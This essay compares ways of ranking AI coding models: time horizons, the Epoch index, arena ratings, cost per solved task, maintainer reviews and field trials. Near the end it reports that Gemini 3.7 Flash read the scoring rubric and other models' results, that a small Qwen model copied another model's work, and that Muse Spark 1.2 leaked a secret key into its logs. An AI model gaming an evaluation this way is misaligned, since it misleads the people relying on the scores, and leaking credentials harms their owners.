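A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be the time an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, so it is not even on every one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model solved about a third of the tasks near that length every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

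The human in the comparison is also a newcomer to the project. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a ten-hour horizon would mean between half an hour and two hours of work for someone who knew the code well.

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings or limited resources. The average score was 3.2 and none exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. METR replies that agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. That supports the trend over time, but the number of hours could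 still be much too high for messy work.

### METR's values and their wide margins

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. They found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, and a model released two months after a rival would have a horizon nearly 50% longer if both were on trend. A gap of that size between two companies' models may therefore be due more to their release dates than to differences between the companies.

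METR needed new tasks because the leading models could already do nearly all of the old ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours on the old tasks was unreliable.

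The interval is so wide mainly because there are few long tasks. METR's expanded set had 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, but METR had successfully timed people on only five of those. The timings are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Adding long tasks is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

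The shape of the curve can also distort the horizon. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve with a high success rate on short tasks has to drop more steeply afterwards, and here it crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, as expected. METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

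METR's staff reply that the intervals make differences between models look weaker than they are. Every model attempts the same tasks, as in a paired test, so tasks that happen to be easy for their length inflate every model's estimated horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that this makes the errors highly correlated between models.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

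METR's change to its own task set is a harder test. The table gives 50% time horizons, in minutes, for the seven models with published values on both sets.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | 95% interval, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
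| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |

All seven models stayed in the same order, even though many of their intervals overlap, but the ratios between their horizons changed a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old set and 1.5 times on the new one, while GPT-5's went from 16 times to 59 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but it judges that this had a relatively small effect. When models are tested on the same tasks, their order is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the size of the gaps between them is much less reliable.

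A few tasks can also favour one model. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the drop came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. METR could compare two leading models properly by drawing many random samples of its tasks and calculating both horizons on each, as it did when comparing harnesses.

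### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is what makes time horizons expensive. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, needs no human times, so it can combine results from many existing benchmarks. It uses a form of item response theory in which each benchmark acts as a single exam question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI estimates all three from the published scores. It can estimate a model's capability from results on only some of the benchmarks, together with other models' results. Accounting for difficulty solves part of the averaging problem, since a 60% on a hard test now counts for more than a 60% on an easy one.

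Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values:

| Model | General ECI | Software ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index, partly because of its record 170 on mathematics, but trails by three on the version that uses only software benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found an older pattern of this kind, with most generations of Claude doing better on software than their general index would suggest. Someone choosing a programming model should therefore ignore the general figure when a software figure exists.

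Epoch AI chose the index's zero and unit by convention, so it makes no sense to call 167 "2% better" than 164. Converting that three-point gap into success rates requires the benchmark's *α*. If *α* were 0.1 per index point, for example, a model three points ahead would be expected to score 57% where the other scored 50%. With a larger *α*, the difference in success rates would be wider.

The main objection is that the index describes models only in relation to one another. A high value means that a model does well on tests where other models do badly, which is weak evidence of whether it is good enough for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

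Some forecasters convert the index into a time horizon to give it units. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with the companies' own figures for real research work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies may define a task differently from METR, but a factor of 33 is too large to ignore. The problem is the conversion to hours rather than the ECI itself, which Epoch AI presents as a way to rank models and follow trends across many tests.

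### The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index

The Coding Agent Index, from Artificial Analysis, also reduces coding results to one score. Each entry is a model in a particular harness, and the score may not hold for the same model in a different harness.

Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, lists Claude Fable 5 at 68.1, Fable 5.1 at 67.2 and GPT-6 Astra at 67.0, and calls this a three-way tie. Artificial Analysis's own figure for Fable 5.1 was almost three points higher than Vellum's, a bigger difference than the 1.1 points separating the three models in Vellum's list. Different settings or dates might explain it. Whatever the cause, a one-point lead on this index is no reason to prefer a model.

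Even a firm lead on a combined index would be hard to interpret. If the index weighted three tests equally, a two-point lead could mean leading by two points on each test, or leading by eight on one and trailing by one on each of the other two. A team would choose differently in those two cases, so it should check the separate scores before using the index.

### Ratings from votes

In a code arena, a user describes a program or web page, two unnamed models build it, and the user votes for the better result. The arena turns thousands of such votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each model a strength and assumes that A beats B with probability

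strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

Arenas usually publish the strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where the same probability is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400)).

*R*A and *R*B are the two ratings. Only the difference between them matters, and it converts directly into a win rate:

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
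| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A 20-point lead means that users prefer the other model 47% of the time. An arena would need roughly 1,200 direct votes between the two models to tell such a lead from an even split. Votes against shared opponents also help, since if model A is rated 100 points above B, and B is rated 100 points above C, users should prefer A to C 76% of the time. That prediction could fail if users liked different models for different kinds of program.

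This is the only proposed scale on which a gap of a given size always has the same plain meaning within one arena. But it measures preference. If two models both build a working online shop and one has better taste in layout, that model might win 64% of the votes and lead by 100 points, with no difference in correctness. It would probably lose no votes over a bug that appears only when two customers buy the last item at the same moment.

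Supporters of arena ratings fairly point out that layout and ease of use are part of good software, and that hidden tests ignore them almost completely. Arena voters also judge answers to requests that people actually make, and no overly strict test suite can reject a good answer. For someone who builds prototypes and web pages, an arena rating may be more relevant than a pass rate on bug fixes. For a team maintaining a payment system, its relevance depends on whether people tend to vote for code that works.

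### Cost per solved task

When two models can both do most of the work, their price matters more. The simplest formula is

cost per solved task = average cost per attempt / pass rate.

On DeepSWE in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a higher pass rate than GPT-5.5 (70% vs. 67%), but it cost $30.90 per solved task, compared with $10.79 for GPT-5.5.

Cursor's early-December figures for CursorBench 4.1 show the same reversal among newer models. The last column treats each score as the share of tasks solved.

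| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 65.4% | $10.67 | $16.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.3% | $48.11 | $78.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.1% | $11.88 | $20.45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48.4% | $1.14 | $2.36 |

Haiku goes from last to first. But a team that chose a model by the last column alone would get one that fails half its tasks. At low effort, Haiku costs just 29 cents per solved task but fails 72% of the tasks it attempts. Retrying only partly helps, because agents tend to fail some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

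The formula leaves out what a failure costs the customer. If an engineer has to step in whenever the agent fails, the expected cost of a task is

cost per attempt + (1 − pass rate) × cost of a failure.

On the DeepSWE figures, Fable 5 costs $14.40 more per attempt and fails three fewer tasks in every hundred, so it is the cheaper choice only if a failure costs more than $480. The threshold is lower on the Ruby on Rails benchmark, where Claude Opus 5 solved two more runs than GPT-5.6 Luna did at extra-high effort. Each additional success cost about $59, perhaps less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. A buyer who expects failures to be expensive could reasonably pay 50 times as much for Opus, even though Luna costs far less per solved task.

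Both calculations assume that someone notices the failure. An undetected bug in working software could cost far more than either threshold, which favours the model with the higher pass rate.

Comparing models by tokens instead of dollars avoids the effect of price changes but can reverse the order again. OODA Loop reports that on a broader Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance. Astra still cost more because its tokens were 2.5 times as expensive as Sol's, at $10 per million read and $50 per million written. To be cheaper, it would have to use less than 40% as many tokens as Sol, given the same mix of reading and writing.

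Time per task matters when a developer is waiting for the result, but it is a poor basis for a general ranking because it depends heavily on which company's computers run the model. METR leaves agents' running times out of its published results for that reason.

### Can any measure say how much better one model is?

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that measures like these can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. That requires a scale with equal steps, like a thermometer's, where each extra degree is the same amount of warming. Lewis doubts that any measure of AI ability has equal steps.

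Inferring ability from a score takes two steps, first from the score to whatever the test measures, and then from that to the ability people care about. Even if both links are loose, a higher score still suggests a better model, but the links must be far tighter to show how much better it is. A student who gets six questions right in a maths quiz is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that the first student is 50% better.

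Vote ratings pass the first step because a gap between two ratings corresponds to a win rate. They fail the second unless winning votes is what matters. The ECI has trouble with both. Its units are equal only if every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI assumes. The benchmarks also change along with the models, since researchers write new tests to separate the current leaders.

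Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of its measures, and noted that these concentrate on programming and mathematics, which companies had specifically tried to improve. Gregory Lewis suggests that part of the acceleration may come from newer benchmarks, which separate reasoning models more sharply than older ones did. If so, the same increase in ability would produce a larger jump in measured ability.

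Time horizon should be the hardest case for this argument, because an hour is a real unit with a true zero. Gregory Lewis answers that on METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points of plain score. The same results therefore form a fairly straight line when plotted as scores and a steep exponential when plotted as time horizons. The exponential may arise because people need many times longer for a task that is only somewhat harder for them.

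Treating hours as a direct measure of ability also leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve. If ability were proportional to hours, the seven hours added by that one update would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides a test of the claim about equal steps. The researchers reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty does rise this way over most of the range, but that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold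 increases.

This confirms the objection for older models, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch, but it matters less for the leading models of late 2026, whose horizons are far beyond it. Between 30 minutes and about 30 hours, multiplying the horizon by a given factor seems to represent a similar increase in difficulty on these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this pattern continues for longer tasks, and the leading models' horizons are now in that longer range.

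They also calculated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. Expressing ability in hours therefore makes it easier to interpret, but adds little information about how far apart the models are.

Gregory Lewis recommends arguing about specific outcomes instead of ability in general, and time horizon can be used that way. If two agents have horizons of eight hours and two hours, both with a *β* of 1, calling the first four times as capable would be unjustified. But the fitted curves predict that on six-hour tasks like METR's, the first would succeed 57% of the time and the second 25%. On five-minute tasks, the rates would be 99% and 96%. A team can compare those predictions with the jobs it has and check them by running both agents on a sample of its own work.

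## Do test differences show up in real development work?

Most research on AI in everyday programming compares developers who use AI with developers who don't, so it can't show whether one model is better than another. Evidence comparing models in real use comes from maintainers who reviewed patches, developers who voted without knowing the models' names, companies that assigned models to tasks at random, and people who built tests around their own code. This evidence is more limited than the benchmark evidence, and the two don't always rank the models in the same order.

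### Maintainers' reviews of passing patches

In METR (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by five models. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified, and most of the patches had passed that benchmark's hidden tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. They could accept a patch or request changes, as with any contribution, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

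The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

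LeadDev reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model. Variation that large could change how models compare. The maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 tasks. If they had accepted a third of GPT-5's and half of Sonnet's, a gap of two percentage points in pass rate would have become a gap of about 12 points in the share of tasks with a mergeable patch.

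METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons, once counting every passing patch as a success and once counting only those the maintainers accepted:

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
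| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by either standard, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last with a model more than a year older. This is consistent with GPT-5's code quality, which METR also found to be substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. However, SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so horizons of a few minutes are extrapolations, and METR trusts only the overall drop in horizons.

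Better test results can also bring little or no gain in review. Claude Opus 4 had nine more passing patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Compared with Sonnet, Opus 4 mainly had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that worked but fell short on code quality.

The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so the difference may come from the reviewer as much as the project.

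The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the complaints. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects gaps of this size to close quickly as models improve. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and GPT-5's successors may not share its weakness. On FrontierCode, which grades code against maintainers' rubrics, GPT-6 Astra matched the best Claude models in September 2026.

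### Blind votes by developers

Cognition compared models inside its code editor, Windsurf, by letting developers send a request to two unnamed models and choose the answer they preferred. The requests covered ordinary work such as finding bugs, running commands and asking how existing code behaves. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in the first week and several upsets. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, beat GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also did better at low reasoning effort than at high.

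Cognition attributes this result to speed. Web-based arenas usually hold back the faster answer until both are ready, but in Windsurf a developer could vote as soon as the first one arrived. That answer was good enough for many requests, so the votes reflect both quality and waiting time.

Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) gives final ratings as of 30 June. Claude Opus 4.6 came first of 13 models with 1,098 ± 14, and Grok Code Fast 1 came last with 911 ± 28. By the Elo formula, Claude Opus 4.6 would win about 75% of votes between the two. GPT-5.5 got 1,022 ± 44, slightly below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1,058 ± 18. Even if the margins of error favoured GPT-5.5, it would win only about 52% of votes against Claude Sonnet 4.5. On DeepSWE's first leaderboard, in May, GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 38 points.

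Cognition sells its own fast coding models, so it benefits from a rule that rewards speed. In the first week, its SWE-1.5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5, and Cognition acknowledged that this could look biased. The final table includes none of Cognition's models.

Voters do tend to favour working code, at least when they can try the program. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 comparisons and cast their own votes without seeing the models' names. They agreed with the original voters 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%). Most disagreements arose when both programs could run but handled input or errors differently.

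*WebCraftBench* (2026) compared people's votes on pairs of web applications with the results of its own automated tests. The two agreed on 168 of 197 pairs, including 49 of the 50 with the widest gaps in test results. In the one exception among those 50, a person chose a polished application that crashed when used for its main purpose over a plainer one that worked. Votes and tests agreed on 119 of the other 147 pairs, or 81%. Reviewers had already checked and corrected all of these votes, so raw arena votes may agree with the tests less often.

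Voters also care whether the model followed their other instructions, such as those about style. Across 31 models, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that correctness and instruction-following together predicted people's preferences much better than either did alone. Such votes are good evidence about small programs that a person can try in a few minutes, but much weaker evidence about changes to a large project, where a fault may take weeks to appear.

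### Random assignment by tool makers

A company that runs a coding tool can assign each task to a model at random and record what users do with the result. Without random assignment, one model could get easier tasks because the people who prefer it use it for different kinds of work.

The coding service cto.new scores models by the share of the agent's opened pull requests that users merged, averaged over the previous 72 hours (Ludden, 2025, *Introducing cto bench*). After 50 days, cheaper models often beat flagships. Gemini 3 Flash typically beat Gemini 3 Pro, which cost about four times as much, and MiniMax M2 consistently beat its successor, M2.1 (Spurrier, 2026, *50 days of cto bench*). Kimi K2.5 went straight to first place, ahead of GPT-5.2 Codex.

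Gemini 3 Flash also beat Gemini 3 Pro in Windsurf, so two different user groups favoured the cheaper model. But cto.new's score does not penalise a model for stopping without opening a pull request, and users may merge code without reading it closely. The company offered its agent for free and uses the results to decide which model handles each task, so it had a financial reason to prefer that cheaper models win. Spurrier gives no pass rates or margins of error, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were.

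Cursor has run randomised tests on its own model, Composer 1.5. It reports that an updated version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the earlier version's, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The updated version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the code. The tests compare two versions of one model, but they show how small the changes in such measures can be.

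Cursor has also argued that scores on CursorBench match users' experience better than public benchmarks do. Its evidence is a chart that sets the scores against a measure taken from live use, where lower is better. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) gives approximate values from this chart, and for four models they point the other way:

| Model | CursorBench (higher is better) | Live use (lower is better) |
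|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 43.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.3 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.2 | 37.9 |

The two highest-scoring models did worst in live use. Someone may have misread the chart, but these values don't support Cursor's claim. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the ranking, because it sells Composer models that it trains to fit its own harness, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes.

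### Tests on users' own code

The company Evil Martians built a benchmark for the makers of Ruby on Rails to find out which model writes the best Rails code (Ruby on Rails, 2026). The Rails Foundation promotes the framework and sells no model, so it has no obvious interest in which model wins.

The 21 tasks are set in an existing application called Writebook. They include bug reports, security findings, performance problems and small features, worded as a developer would file them. Each has a solution built on one Rails function that the description doesn't name. Every model attempted each task three times in the same plain harness, with a command line as its only tool. Hidden tests checked the program's behaviour, so a model could pass without using the Rails function. The first round of eight models took 504 runs and cost $491.

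Kryukov and Petrov published these results for 12 models in August 2026, all at default reasoning effort:

| Model | Runs solved, out of 63 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 84% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52 | 83% |
| GLM 5.3 | 50 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 79% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 73% |
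| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45 | 71% |
| GLM 5.2 | 42 | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 | 65% |

The top three models finished within one run of each other, and the first and last were 27 percentage points apart. All eight models in the first round solved the same six tasks on every attempt. On the other 15 tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in 40 of 45 runs (89%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 23 (51%).

Kryukov and Petrov advise treating each score as 21 observations with about five points of noise either way. That may understate the noise, because five points is the standard error for 63 independent runs at an 80% success rate, and these runs are three attempts at each of 21 tasks. As a measure of Rails work in general, each score has a standard error somewhere between 5 and 9 points. The gap between first and last place would still stand out from that noise, but most of the ranking in between would not.

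The models' ranking on the Rails tasks only partly matches their ranking on the public tests. Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by about 16 points on Terminal-Bench 4 and by four points on DeepSWE, but it succeeded in four more runs than Sol on Rails. This may be because Kimi's default setting was maximum effort and Sol's was medium. The short Rails tasks also resemble the tasks in DeepSWE more than those in Terminal-Bench. A team with tasks like these would have overestimated Sol's advantage if it had relied on Terminal-Bench.

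The runs also differed in ways that the pass rate doesn't measure. Kryukov and Petrov found that Fable 5 used the intended Rails function in 35% of its runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 8%, a much wider gap than in their scores. In the other runs, the model usually wrote its own version, which the team would have to maintain. When Fable 5 failed, it had usually edited the wrong files, while the GPT-5.6 models had usually edited the right files incorrectly. This pattern is tentative because each model failed only a few times, but it could help reviewers decide what to look for.

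In September, GLM 5.3 Flash solved 52 runs for a total of $3.31, matching Grok 4.6 at a fifteenth of the cost (Ruby on Rails, 2026). The benchmark has since added feature requests in a second application and multi-step work, according to Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI*.

AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* describes a useful test run by a single developer, in which each model builds a chat application, checks it by running it, and then reviews its own work. Nineteen models scored between 91 and 96 out of 100, and the developer treats a difference of one or two points as noise. Their runs cost between $1.50 and about $45 each. A small version of Qwen 3.8 running on the developer's own computer scored 51. It used the main programming library correctly, but its application had broken streaming and no tests.

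Two runs in this test were invalid because Gemini 3.7 Flash had read the scoring rubric and other models' results, and the small Qwen had copied from an application another model built. After the developer moved this material where the models couldn't access it, Gemini scored 93 on a clean run. The developer estimated that Qwen's copied work would have earned about 75, or 24 points more than its clean score.

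### Why field studies rarely settle the question

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The paper's main estimate is that AI use caused a 46% increase. The rest of the rise reflects changes that affected everyone at the company.

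Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out during the study. AI users didn't detectably pull further ahead of their colleagues after any of these releases, as they might have if the newer models were much more useful. The estimated extra gains ranged from −22% to +17%, and none was statistically significant. A made-up release date, included as a check, gave an estimate of +9%.

This doesn't show that the models were equally good. The company's records don't show which model each developer used, and developers could switch at any time. By the last release, only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. Differences between users were also far larger than any other differences. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

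Human review can also hide a difference between models. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled during the study, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. If reviewers are already the bottleneck, a model that writes code faster only increases the number of pull requests waiting for review.

Epoch AI analysed the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. Over a year, the share of working days on which a contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided rose from 2% to 8%. Language models estimated those times, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between coding models.

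Large companies have enough data to compare models, but they rarely assign models at random. A trial needs about 700 pull requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between merge rates of 85% and 90%. In April 2026, the 246 longest-observed developers in He and colleagues' study wrote about 12,000. A real trial would need more than 700 per model, because one developer's pull requests resemble each other, but a company with this many pull requests could probably finish it within a month.

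### How a team can compare two models

A smaller team can get a useful answer from work it has already finished:

1. Decide what would change the choice, such as a ten-point difference in mergeable code, before seeing any results.
2. Draw 40 recent changes at random from the kinds of work the agent will do. Restore the code to its earlier state, remove the later history, and use the original ticket as the instruction. Check that the tests don't demand anything the ticket left out.
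3. Give both models the same harness, instructions and time limit, at the effort settings the team would pay for. To compare finished products instead, use each developer's native harness.
4. Keep solutions, grading notes and passwords out of reach. In the Rails benchmark, Muse Spark 1.2 printed a secret access key into its logs.
5. Run each model three times on each task, which makes 240 runs, and record the cost of each.
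6. Have a colleague review the first attempt at each task if it passed, without knowing which model wrote it. The same person should review both models' patches for a task, in random order. Mix in some human patches, as METR did, to see how strict the reviewer is.

Rails teams can use the benchmark's harness, lemans, which Ruby on Rails (2026) presents with example commands and reports. If a language model helps with the reviews, it shouldn't come from the developer of either model being compared, because a model may favour its own work. *AgentLens* (2026) checks its model judges for this bias. It also compares two agents' full records on the same task, which can show how each agent recovers from errors and checks its work.

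Suppose the team gets these results, with reviews taking 15 minutes each and a reviewer's time costing $100 an hour:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs passed, out of 120 | 87 (72.5%) | 78 (65.0%) |
| Cost per run | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| First attempts passed, out of 40 | 29 | 26 |
| First attempts the reviewer would merge | 16 | 19 |
| Cost per mergeable change, with review | $50 | $36 |

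The team should first compare the pass rates task by task. Say A did better on ten tasks, B did better on five, and they tied on 25. If the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 31 points, the standard error of A's 7.5-point lead is 31/√40, or about 5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +17, so the team can't rule out that the two models perform equally well. Halving the interval's width would take about 160 tasks.

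B produced mergeable changes for only three more tasks than A, too small a difference for a paired test to distinguish from chance. The costs are more informative. A's 40 first attempts cost $80 and its 29 reviews cost $725, or $50 for each of its 16 mergeable changes. B's cost was $36 per mergeable change. That would rise only to $38 if B cost $2.00 per run, as A does, so most of B's cost advantage comes from wasting less of the reviewer's time.

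That advantage could still be luck, since it rests on the same three tasks. The team could start with B, which is cheaper to run anyway, and then assign new tickets to A or B at random for a few months. It could then compare A and B by counting merged changes, later reversals and hours of review.
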